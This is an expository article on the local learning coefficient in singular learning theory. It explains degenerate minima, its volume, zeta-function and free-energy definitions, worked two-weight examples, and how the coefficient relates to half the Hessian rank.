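# The Local Learning Coefficient of a Trained Neural Network

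## Trained networks, loss landscapes and degenerate minima

For a given setting of a neural network's weights, the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the volume of nearby settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss decreases. Researchers use it as a measure of how complex a trained network is. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed since the late 1990s. For most networks, nobody can calculate the exact coefficient, so the figures in published experiments are estimates obtained by sampling.

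### Weights, losses and minima

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. If there are d of them, each setting is a list w of d numbers, or a point in a d-dimensional weight space. Training moves the weights through this space and stops at a point that fits the data. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes a trained network as a single point. We can then study the network by studying the weight space around that point.

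The loss measures how badly the network predicts at a given parameter setting w. If the network assigns probability p(y|x,w) to the correct output y for an input x, the loss on that example is −log p(y|x,w), which is large when the probability is low. The cross-entropy loss of image classifiers and language models has this form. So does squared error, up to constants, if one assumes Gaussian noise on the outputs.

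The training loss, Lₙ(w), is the average loss over the n training examples. The population loss, L(w), is the average over the whole distribution from which the examples come. Training uses Lₙ because nobody has access to the full distribution. However, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the LLC at a local minimum of L, meaning a point w* where no nearby point has a lower population loss.

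The important quantity near such a minimum is the excess loss, K(w) = L(w) − L(w*). It is closely related to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of a model from the truth is the average, over true data, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, writes the population loss as L(w) = S + D(w), where D(w) is the divergence of the model at w from the truth and S is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove. Since S does not depend on w, it cancels in the excess loss, leaving K(w) = D(w) − D(w*). If the network at w* reproduces the true distribution exactly, D(w*) is zero and the excess loss equals the divergence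 D(w).

It helps to picture the loss as height above weight space, a loss landscape. The gradient, the vector of first derivatives, points uphill, and gradient descent takes small steps the other way. At a smooth minimum the gradient is zero, so the shape of the ground depends on higher derivatives. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, and for a small step v away from the minimum

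K(w* + v) ≈ ½ vᵀHv.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its direction. If every eigenvalue is positive, the minimum is isolated and the loss around it is bowl-shaped. A minimum with at least one zero eigenvalue is degenerate. Along a zero-eigenvalue direction, the loss may stay constant, or it may rise so slowly that its second derivative at the minimum is zero, as w⁴ does at w = 0.

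### A network with two weights

Two weights in series are enough to produce a degenerate minimum. Take f(x) = w₁w₂x, and let the data follow a line of slope 1 with Gaussian noise of variance 1, with inputs whose mean square is also 1. The excess loss works out as

K(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

This is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. The minima form a hyperbola through (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1), with a mirror branch where both weights are negative, and every point on it computes the same function, f(x) = x. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*, illustrate the same kind of valley for a two-layer linear network and attribute it to a symmetry. Multiplying one weight by g and dividing the other by g leaves their product unchanged. They prove that any such loss-preserving transformation maps a minimum to another minimum.

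On the curve, the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²). Its determinant, w₁²w₂² − 1, is zero there, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other is w₁² + w₂². At (1, 1), the eigenvalue 2 has eigenvector (1, 1), which points across the valley, and the eigenvalue 0 has eigenvector (1, −1), which points along it. Moving across the valley to (1.1, 1.1) raises the loss by about 0.022. A step of the same length along it, to (1.1, 0.9), raises the loss by 0.00005, and only because the valley floor curves slightly away from the straight step.

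In the same network, the training loss and the population loss usually have different minima, because a finite sample will rarely have a least-squares slope of exactly 1. If the slope is 1.03, gradient descent on the training loss settles on the curve w₁w₂ = 1.03, where the excess population loss is 0.00045. The trained weights are then close to a minimum of the population loss but not at one, as is typical of real networks.

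Changing the data can change the kind of degeneracy. If the true slope is 0 instead of 1, the excess loss becomes ½w₁²w₂² and the minima are the two coordinate axes. At (1, 0) there is still one flat direction and one curved one. At the origin, where the axes cross, every second derivative is zero. Either weight can change without raising the loss as long as the other stays at zero, but changing both raises it. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, host Daniel Filan says this happens in neural networks generally. Some settings allow a change in one way or another but not in both at once, so the set of equally good settings is not a smooth surface.

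### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics rests on two conditions that exclude all of this. The first is identifiability: different parameter settings must give different probability distributions. The second concerns the Fisher information matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of

∂ log p(y|x,w)/∂wᵢ · ∂ log p(y|x,w)/∂wⱼ

over the data. It measures how sharply the model's predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, and the condition is that it be positive definite, and so invertible, at every setting. A model that meets both conditions is regular, and any other model is singular. Fitting y = wx with a single weight is regular, since each w gives its own slope and a small change in w always changes the predictions.

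Watanabe notes that the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are equal at a minimum where the model reproduces the truth, so the Fisher matrix is non-invertible there exactly when the minimum is degenerate. For regression, the introductory post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* states that the Fisher matrix is non-invertible exactly when the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are linearly dependent as functions of the input. In the two-weight network those derivatives are w₂x and w₁x. Both are multiples of x, so the matrix is non-invertible everywhere in weight space, not only at the minima.

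Practical networks fail the conditions for a similar reason. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it does not change the network's behaviour. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, show that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at all nontrivial weight settings. This conflicts with the usual description, given for instance by Lau and colleagues, that the degenerate settings of machine-learning models form a set of measure zero, meaning one with no volume. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), networks of virtually any architecture are singular. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, says the same of almost all models that extract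 hidden structure, including mixture models, matrix factorizations and Boltzmann machines.

Non-identifiability is sometimes harmless. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives a different point in weight space with the same function, but the two points are not connected. In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) explain that each continuous symmetry of the loss produces a zero eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum, while permutations of units produce none because they are discrete.

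Continuous degeneracy can also be mild. In the AXRP interview, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gives the example of a loss with ten variables that is a sum of only eight squares. The other two variables are free, and deleting them leaves a regular model in eight variables. Murfet and colleagues call a model minimally singular when its loss has this form, in suitable coordinates, near every minimum. The two-weight network with target slope 1 is minimally singular, with one square and one free direction. With target slope 0 it is not, because its minima form two crossing lines, which no change of coordinates can turn into a smooth curve. Singular models need new theory mainly because of cases like this crossing, since free variables alone would require little.

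### Why counting weights misleads

For a regular model the number of parameters is a respectable measure of complexity, and there is a derivation behind it. Bayesian statisticians compare models by their marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data after averaging over all its parameter settings according to a prior. Minus the logarithm of this probability is the free energy, and a lower value means a better model. Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion of 1978 approximates it by

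nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n,

where ŵ is the best-fitting setting. The first term rewards fit and the second charges a fixed price per parameter.

The derivation approximates the loss around ŵ as a quadratic and integrates the resulting Gaussian, which involves dividing by the square root of the Hessian's determinant. In the two-weight network, that determinant is zero at a population minimum. Murfet and colleagues observe that the criterion, taken at face value, would almost never favour a deep network because d is so large, and that this conclusion comes from applying the formula where its assumptions fail. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) warn in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* that this mistake can lead statisticians to select the wrong model.

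Lengthening the chain of weights shows the trouble without any Bayesian theory. The model f(x) = w₁w₂⋯wₘx learns only one slope, the product of its weights. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) finds that the Hessian of its loss has exactly one non-zero eigenvalue at every global minimum, whatever m is.

Evidence from large networks points the same way but is less clear. Kühn and Rosenow trained a ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and found only about 900 directions of high curvature. That number depends partly on how they prepared the data. They kept 100 directions of input variation at full strength and suppressed the rest, and with the original variances the break in the curvature spectrum is less distinct. Most of the remaining directions are also only nearly flat. Rescaling the hidden units gives 256 exact symmetries,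 one per unit, but the far more numerous symmetries of a purely linear network hold only approximately when the network has ReLUs. Still, counting all 410,880 directions equally leaves out most of the geometry.

Lau and colleagues point to pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network, and distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, as signs that the information a network holds is only loosely tied to its size. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) gives an extreme example from fine-tuning, a method that can update a language model by training as few as one parameter. This result applies only to what fine-tuning adds, since the model still relies mostly on its frozen weights.

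*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity". In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, a measure of effective dimension falls as ResNet image networks become wider or deeper, even though they gain parameters. Parameter count also cannot distinguish two networks of the same architecture when one has learned real labels and the other has memorized random ones, although only the first has learned anything that generalizes to new data.

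In proofs published between 1999 and 2010, Watanabe showed that the free energy of a singular model grows as nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, where w₀ minimizes the population loss. The global learning coefficient λ replaces the d/2 in the Bayesian formula and equals it when the model is regular. In 2023, Lau, Furman, Wang, Murfet and Wei restricted the coefficient to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. Their paper, *The Local Learning Coefficient*, appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025.

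The restriction matters because the global coefficient describes a whole model and data distribution, whereas training produces one point. When the target slope is 0, the settings (1, 0) and (0, 0) of the two-weight network compute the same function and have the same loss, but the loss landscape has a different shape around each. Neither the parameter count nor the global coefficient can distinguish them. The LLC is a narrower measure, of how complex the particular solution found by training is.

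## Defining the learning coefficient at a single parameter

To define the LLC, choose a parameter setting w* that is a local minimum of the population loss. Draw a closed ball B around it, small enough that no point in the ball has a lower loss than w*. Then choose a tolerance ε > 0 and keep only the points of the ball whose excess loss K(w) is at most ε. Call the volume of these points V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and it follows the law

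V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient at w*, written λ(w*). The integer m, which is at least 1, is the multiplicity, and c is a positive constant. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, an earlier version of the paper that introduced the LLC, obtain the local coefficient by applying Watanabe's theory for whole models to the ball alone.

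A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so a comparatively large set of settings near w* does almost as well as w* itself, and the minimum is more degenerate. For a network with d weights, λ is at most d/2. In the lecture slides *Singular learning theory*, Pepin Lehalleur (2024) states this bound for any smooth enough loss. It holds because such a loss rises at most quadratically from a minimum. Near w*, K(w) is at most C times the squared distance from w* for some constant C, so the low-loss set contains a ball of radius √(ε/C), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2).

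### Three losses in two weights

The simplest case is the bowl K = w₁² + w₂². The points with K ≤ ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. Making the bowl steeper changes only the constant factor in the area. For K = aw₁² + bw₂², the disc becomes an ellipse of area πε/√(ab), so λ and m stay the same.

A very small network can produce the loss K = w₁²w₂⁴. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) considers a network with one hidden unit, which multiplies the input x by a weight a and raises the result to the power r. A second weight b multiplies the unit's output, so the network's output is baʳxʳ. If r = 2 and the correct output is always zero, the excess loss is proportional to b²a⁴.

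Replacing the ball with the square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1 simplifies the integral for the area and does not affect λ or m. At a given nonzero w₂, K ≤ ε when |w₁| ≤ √ε/w₂². When |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), every w₁ in the square satisfies K ≤ ε, and for larger |w₂| the range of w₁ narrows. Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The ε^(1/4) term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

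Apart from a factor of ½, K = w₁²w₂² is the excess loss of the earlier two-weight network with target slope 0. The same integration gives an area of 4√ε + 2√ε(−log ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because the two axes of minima cross. At distance t from the origin along either axis, the low-loss strip has a width proportional to √ε/t, so the stretch from t to 2t contributes the same area whatever t is, and the number of such stretches grows like −log ε.

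| Excess loss | Area with K ≤ ε | λ | m | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.080 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2)(−log ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.0041 |

At a tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss region covers almost a fifth of the square (total area 4) for w₁²w₂⁴, compared with less than a ten-thousandth for the bowl.

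The multiplicity affects estimates of the exponent made from volumes at finite tolerances. Between the two tolerances in the table, the area for w₁²w₂² falls by a factor of 55, which gives an estimate of 0.43 instead of 0.5. The error shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/(−log ε).

In the two-weight network with target slope 0, the parameters (1, 0) and (0, 0) have the same learning coefficient but different multiplicities. Near (1, 0) the loss behaves like w₂², so the parameters with loss below ε form a strip of width proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. At the origin λ is also 1/2, but m = 2.

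The exponent can also be expressed in bits. Singling out a region that fills a fraction p of the ball requires −log₂ p bits. When m = 1, halving a small ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), which adds about λ bits. Each halving adds one bit for the bowl but only a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴, so there ε must fall sixteenfold to add a whole bit. When m is greater than 1, each halving adds slightly less than λ bits, and the number approaches λ as ε shrinks. Lau and colleagues accordingly describe the LLC as the information needed to nudge a model towards w* and away from other settings.

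### Three equivalent definitions

Measuring volumes directly is impractical beyond a few weights, and most proofs use a different definition. The local zeta function of K is

ζ(z) = ∫_B K(w)^z dw.

The integral is finite for positive z, but for negative z the integrand becomes infinite at the minima, and the integral diverges if z is negative enough. ζ extends to the whole complex plane except at its poles, the points where it is infinite. The largest pole is −λ, with order m.

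In the three examples the integrals are easy. The bowl, integrated over a disc of radius 1, gives π/(z + 1), which has a pole at −1. Over the square, w₁²w₂⁴ gives 4/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)), whose largest pole is −1/4. The loss w₁²w₂² gives 4/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order 2 at −1/2. These agree with the volumes because one can compute ζ by grouping points according to their loss. If V(ε) = ε^λ for tolerances up to 1, the integral becomes

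∫₀¹ ε^z · λε^(λ−1) dε = λ/(z + λ),

with its pole at −λ. Pepin Lehalleur puts the same idea without complex numbers: λ is the supremum of the values s for which K^(−s) has a finite integral near w*.

Another definition reads λ off the exponents of a suitable change of coordinates. Products of powers such as w₁²w₂⁴ are easy to integrate, and a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, resolution of singularities, allows any analytic loss to be put in that form. A function is analytic if a convergent power series represents it near every point. The theorem supplies patches of new coordinates u in which

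K = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

while the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume is a positive function times u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). The LLC is then the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/2kⱼ over all patches around w* and all coordinates with kⱼ > 0. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that reach this minimum.

For the bowl, substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns K into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and scales volume by a factor of |u₁|. The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent. That leaves k₁ = 1 and h₁ = 1, which gives λ = 2/2 = 1, as before.

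The same substitution handles Pepin Lehalleur's example K = w₁²w₂²(w₁ + w₂)², which is harder to integrate directly. Its minima are three lines through the origin. K becomes u₁⁶u₂²(1 + u₂)², so u₁ contributes (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 and each of the other factors contributes 1/2. The LLC at the origin is the smallest of these, 1/3, which is lower than the 1/2 elsewhere on the lines. When only two lines cross, the LLC at the crossing stays at 1/2 and only the multiplicity rises. For the three lines, the multiplicity is m = 1 because only u₁ reaches the minimum, although the slides list it as 3.

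Since the hⱼ and kⱼ are whole numbers, λ is always rational, as Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note for the real log canonical threshold. Conventions differ between papers. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, like Pepin Lehalleur, write k for the full exponent of the loss, so their formula is (h + 1)/k. Graziani uses a threshold equal to 2λ.

The definition that connects the LLC to statistics uses the local free energy. With a prior density φ over the weights and n training examples, it is

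Fₙ(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

and Lau and colleagues give its expansion as

Fₙ(B) = nLₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_P(1).

The last term stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The coefficient of log n is the LLC.

A volume exponent appears in this formula because the posterior mass near w* is roughly proportional to V(1/n). Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, an economics paper about how people choose between explanations, notes that n observations effectively rule out settings whose excess loss is much larger than 1/n. The posterior spreads over the rest. Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a constant. Pepin Lehalleur attributes to Arnold, Gusein-Zade and Varchenko the full theorem that volumes, poles and integrals of exp(−nK)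 all yield the same λ and m.

With 60,000 examples, log n is 11.0 and log log n is 2.4. At the crossing of the two axes, the λ term therefore adds 5.5 to the free energy and the multiplicity term subtracts 2.4, which is not negligible. Differences in loss matter even more, because the formula multiplies them by n. At this sample size, a gap of 0.001 in the training loss changes the free energy as much as a difference of about 5.5 in the LLC. Lau and colleagues therefore warn that a lower LLC is evidence of greater posterior mass only between parameter settings with equal loss.

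### What the definition requires

The LLC is meant to depend only on w*, so the ball B used in every formula so far must be small enough not to affect it. For example, let K = w₁²w₂⁴ and w* = (0, 0.1). In a ball of radius 0.05 around w*, w₂ stays away from zero, so K behaves like w₁² and the volume exponent is 1/2. A ball of radius 0.2 also contains minima with w₂ = 0. Low-loss settings are far more plentiful near those minima, so the exponent drops to 1/4.

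Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, remove this dependence by defining the LLC as the limit of the exponent as the ball shrinks. They prove that the exponent stops changing once the ball is small enough. The exponent cannot fall as the ball shrinks, because shrinking can only remove low-loss points, and resolution of singularities shows that it can take only finitely many values.

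The order of the limits matters. In Jin's definition, ε goes to zero for a fixed ball before the ball shrinks. If the ball shrank first, with ε fixed, every point in it would eventually fall within the tolerance, and V(ε) would be the volume of the ball.

Lau and colleagues use a fixed ball and require w* to be at least as degenerate as any other minimum of equal loss in the ball. Any minimum satisfies this condition once the ball is small enough, so the condition restricts only the radius, not which minima have an LLC. If K^(−s) has a finite integral over a small ball around w*, it also has a finite integral around every point inside that ball, so no nearby minimum of equal loss can have a lower LLC than w*. This property, called lower semicontinuity, means that the LLC can drop at special points, such as the crossing of three lines, but cannot jump up at one. Jin also shows that the set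 of best-fitting parameters divides into finitely many connected pieces, with a constant LLC on each.

The prior does not affect the exponent λ as long as it is continuous and positive at w*. In a small enough ball around w*, it then lies between two positive constants, and constant factors affect only c. A smooth, invertible change of weight coordinates does not change λ for the same reason. A prior that vanishes at w* would change the exponent. With one weight and K = w², a flat prior gives a mass proportional to ε^(1/2), but a prior proportional to w² gives ε^(3/2). Gaussian priors are positive everywhere, so the positivity condition causes no difficulty in practice.

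Other assumptions are harder to justify for real networks. One is analyticity, which resolution of singularities requires. Smoothness alone is too weak. For example, the function exp(−1/w²), set to zero at w = 0, is smooth, but the set where it is below ε has length 2/√(−log ε), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε as ε → 0.

Muta and Imaizumi note that the activation functions tanh, sigmoid and GELU are analytic, but the widely used ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. They leave ReLU networks to future work. Lau and colleagues say that the standard assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for many of the results, and that one can often relax them case by case. A ReLU network may therefore still obey the volume law, but the general theorem does not guarantee it.

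The expansion of the free energy also needs a condition called relatively finite variance. Let r be the loss at w minus the loss at w* on a single example. The average of r over the data distribution is the excess loss K(w), and the condition is that, for some constant c > 0,

E[r] ≥ c · E[r²]

throughout the ball. In other words, a setting that is nearly as good as w* on average must also behave nearly the same on individual examples. In particular, all the equally good minima in the ball must make the same predictions.

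This can fail when no parameter makes the model match the true distribution. Suppose the outputs are points in a plane, scattered around the origin with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each direction, and the model can predict only points on the unit circle. Every prediction on the circle has the same population loss, but the mean of a finite sample lies to one side of the origin, and predictions on that side have lower training loss. For two predictions a distance δ apart, the total training losses typically differ by about δ√n, which for large n is much larger than any fixed multiple of log n. The low-loss volume is unaffected, since it depends only on the population loss, but its exponent no longer determines the free energy to order log n.

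Relatively finite variance holds automatically when the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, which researchers can arrange by generating the training labels with a target network of the same architecture. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for experiments on real data.

The definition also assumes that w* is a minimum of the population loss. Trained weights usually are not at a minimum. For example, the two-weight network stopped on the curve w₁w₂ = 1.03. Any ball around such weights contains a region of lower population loss, so as ε goes to zero, the volume of points in the ball with L(w) ≤ L(w*) + ε approaches a positive number instead of zero, and there is no exponent to measure at that point. The theoretical LLC is defined at a nearby minimum, while sampling procedures start from the trained weights.

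### Minima with the same loss and different coefficients

Lau and colleagues built a two-weight example to show how much the LLC can vary within one model:

K = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴.

The minima are the line w₁ = 1 and the origin. Near the line, the second factor is positive and K behaves like (w₁ − 1)², so the low-loss set is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2. Near the origin, the first factor is close to 1 and K behaves like the eighth power of the distance from the origin. The low-loss set is a disc of radius about ε^(1/8) and area about πε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

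Counting free directions would give the opposite ranking, because one weight can change freely along the line, whereas any small movement away from the origin raises the loss. However, the loss rises so slowly near the origin that, at small tolerances, there is more low-loss volume around it than around the line. If we ignore sampling noise, the posterior mass near the line shrinks like n^(−1/2) and the mass near the origin like n^(−1/4). The origin therefore eventually has more mass, though a ten-thousandfold increase in data raises the ratio of its mass to the line's only tenfold.

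An isolated minimum can equally be the less degenerate one. In Jin's main example, a worker explains a disappointing career by her ability q and her circumstances c, and the excess loss is

K = ½q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²]

for some constant d between 0 and 1. The data fit perfectly if her ability is zero, whatever her circumstances, or if q and c both happen to equal d. On the line q = 0 the LLC is 1/2. At the isolated point the loss is an ordinary quadratic bowl and the LLC is 1. Jin proves that, under the conditions above, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the lowest LLC. The worker comes to blame her ability, although the other explanation fits just as well.

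Watanabe's coefficient for the whole model is the smallest LLC among the global minima, so it is 1/4 in the line-and-origin example and 1/2 in Jin's. It doesn't describe the minima with higher values. For instance, in Graziani's network with r = 2, when the correct output is zero, this coefficient is 1/4, which is the LLC at any setting where the inner weight a is zero. If a is nonzero and the outer weight b is zero, the network computes the same function but the LLC is 1/2.

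Muta and Imaizumi work out a larger case, a linear network that multiplies its input by three weight matrices in turn. It has 5 inputs, hidden layers of 3 and 2 units, and 1 output, for a total of 23 weights. The correct output is always zero, so the network makes no error if any one of the matrices is zero. They consider three settings of the weights, each with one matrix at zero and the other two having ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

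When the output matrix is zero, a nearby setting computes the zero function only if both output weights are zero, so the excess loss behaves like a sum of two squares and λ = 1. When the middle matrix is zero, the output depends on a weighted combination of its two rows. All three entries of that combination must be zero, so λ = 3/2. When the input matrix is zero, the later layers combine its three rows into one row of five entries, so λ = 5/2. In general, the LLC at these settings is half the output width times the width of the layer that feeds the zero matrix. Muta and Imaizumi's numerical section gives 1/2 for the setting with a zero output matrix, but their formula gives 1.

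All three values are far below 23/2, the value for a regular model with as many weights. The network also computes the zero function when every weight is zero, and this setting is at least as degenerate as any other perfect setting. Multiplying all the weights of a perfect setting by the same small positive number gives another perfect setting with the same LLC, and the smaller the number, the closer the new setting is to the all-zero point. By lower semicontinuity, the LLC at that point cannot exceed the LLC of any other perfect setting, so it equals the global coefficient and is at most 1. If training ends with only the input matrix at zero, as in the example, the LLC is 5/2, at least two and a half times the global coefficient.

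## The coefficient compared with half the Hessian rank

The rank of the Hessian at a minimum is its number of non-zero eigenvalues, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves at second order. Half the rank often equals the LLC and never exceeds it. Any difference comes from directions along which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic.

### Minima where the two agree

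At a regular minimum, all d eigenvalues of the Hessian H are positive and the LLC is d/2, half the rank. Lau and colleagues point out that the sizes of the eigenvalues affect the free energy only through the term ½ log det H, which does not grow with the number of examples.

The two numbers also agree at minimally singular minima. Suppose that the minima near w* form a smooth surface of dimension k, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to it. The Morse-Bott lemma then supplies coordinates in which

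K = y₁² + y₂² + ⋯ + y²_(d−k).

The low-loss set is a tube of radius √ε around the surface, and its volume is proportional to ε^((d−k)/2). The LLC is therefore (d − k)/2, which is half the Hessian rank because the Hessian has d − k non-zero eigenvalues.

The two-weight network with target slope 1 has excess loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which becomes y² in the coordinates w₁ and y = (w₁w₂ − 1)/√2. The Hessian therefore has rank 1 and the LLC is 1/2, half the rank, everywhere on the hyperbola of minima.

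For the polynomial networks that Graziani studies, the LLC usually equals half the Hessian rank. The derivative of the map from weights to the functions they compute has maximum rank at almost all weight settings. If the network at such a setting reproduces the truth exactly, the LLC there is half that rank and the multiplicity is 1.

This holds even where the set of functions the network can represent crosses itself. Several unrelated weight settings can compute the function at the crossing, but each one's neighbourhood maps to a single branch of the set. In one of Graziani's examples, three families of settings compute such a function. In all three, the rank is 8 and the LLC is 4, as at ordinary settings of that network.

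### Splitting off the quadratic part

The general relation comes from the splitting lemma, a result in singularity theory. Near any local minimum of an analytic loss, there are coordinates (u, v) in which

K = |u|² + Res(v).

Here u has r coordinates, where r is the Hessian rank, and v has the other d − r. The remainder Res(v) is never negative, and its value, gradient and second derivatives are all zero at w*.

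To prove the lemma, Muta and Imaizumi first rotate the weight coordinates so that u runs along the curved directions and v along the flat ones. For each fixed v near w*, the loss as a function of u is a bowl with a single lowest point. They shift u to put that point at u = 0, and call the loss there Res(v). Lastly, they stretch u to make the bowl round, so that the loss is |u|² + Res(v).

In these coordinates, exp(−nK) is a function of u multiplied by a function of v. Its integral over a small box is a product of two integrals, so minus its logarithm is a sum. The first integral contributes (r/2) log n, which gives

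λ(w*) = r/2 + λ(Res),

where λ(Res) is the LLC of the remainder, or zero if the remainder vanishes throughout a neighbourhood. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) contains the general rule. When a loss is a sum of two functions of separate variables, the exponents add, and the multiplicity is the sum of the two multiplicities minus 1. Since |u|² has multiplicity 1, any logarithm in the volume law comes from the remainder.

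It follows that r ≤ 2λ(w*). Muta and Imaizumi prove this inequality for every local minimum of an analytic population loss, whether or not the network fits the data perfectly. In their proof, deleting Res(v) never raises the loss at any point, so the low-loss set can only grow and the exponent cannot increase. They credit an appendix by Wang and colleagues (2025) with an earlier sketch of the idea, and they use the inequality in a bound on generalization error. MacKay's effective parameter count, which gives small eigenvalues less weight, never exceeds the rank, so it is also at most 2λ.

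The coefficient equals half the Hessian rank only if Res(v) is zero throughout a neighbourhood, because any other remainder has a positive exponent. The minimum is then regular or minimally singular.

The same decomposition limits how far the LLC can exceed half the rank. A function that is never negative cannot have cubic terms as its lowest-order terms, so Res(v) starts at order four or higher. It is therefore at most a constant times |v|⁴, and its low-loss set contains a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/4) in d − r dimensions. This makes λ(Res) at most (d − r)/4, and so

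r/2 ≤ λ(w*) ≤ (d + r)/4.

For polynomial networks, Graziani tightens the upper bound by subtracting the number of continuous symmetries from d. The tighter bound applies to settings where the architecture itself has not degenerated.

### A bound from the set of minima

Another upper bound applies when a smooth surface of minima passes through w*. If the surface has dimension k, its codimension, the number of directions that lead off it, is d − k, and λ(w*) is at most (d − k)/2. The argument is the same as for λ ≤ d/2, with a tube around the surface in place of a ball. Lau and colleagues connect this bound with symmetry, since continuous symmetries that move w* trace out such a surface. The bound decreases as the number of these symmetries grows.

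Together the bounds give r ≤ 2λ ≤ d − k. They are equal when the loss has nonzero curvature in every direction off the surface, as at a minimally singular minimum. Otherwise 2λ can lie strictly between them. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) works through an example with three parameters.

A model predicts the number of heads when someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice. Its three parameters are the bias of each coin and the probability of picking the first one. The actual data come from a fair coin. If both coins in the model are fair, the probability of picking the first one doesn't affect the prediction, so the minima form a line, which has codimension 2.

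Changing the average bias of the two coins changes the expected number of heads, and the loss rises quadratically. When each coin is equally likely, biasing them by equal and opposite amounts θ leaves the expected number of heads the same and changes the probability of each outcome only in proportion to θ². The excess loss is then about 8θ⁴. In suitable coordinates, K behaves like u² + 8v⁴, so the LLC is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. This is between half the Hessian rank, which is 1/2, and half the codimension, which is 1.

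Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, gives a formula for losses of this type. Suppose that r directions are curved, and that along the other d − r the loss rises like the 2m-th power of distance. If the effects of these directions on the predictions are also linearly independent, in a sense that he makes precise, then

2λ = r + (d − r)/m.

Each curved direction counts as one parameter and each flatter direction as 1/m of a parameter. If the chance of picking each coin is fixed at one half, the coin model has one direction of each kind and m = 2, so it counts as having one and a half parameters. Allowing that chance to vary adds a completely free direction, which counts as zero parameters.

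### Directions without second-order curvature

Hessian rank doesn't distinguish directions in which the loss grows more slowly than quadratically from directions in which it stays constant, so it can order minima incorrectly by degeneracy. The loss x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ has rank 0 at the origin because all its second derivatives are zero there, but each variable contributes 1/4 to the LLC, for a total of 3/4. The loss x² in the same three variables has rank 1 and an LLC of 1/2. The quartic is therefore less degenerate by LLC, even though its lower rank makes it appear more degenerate.

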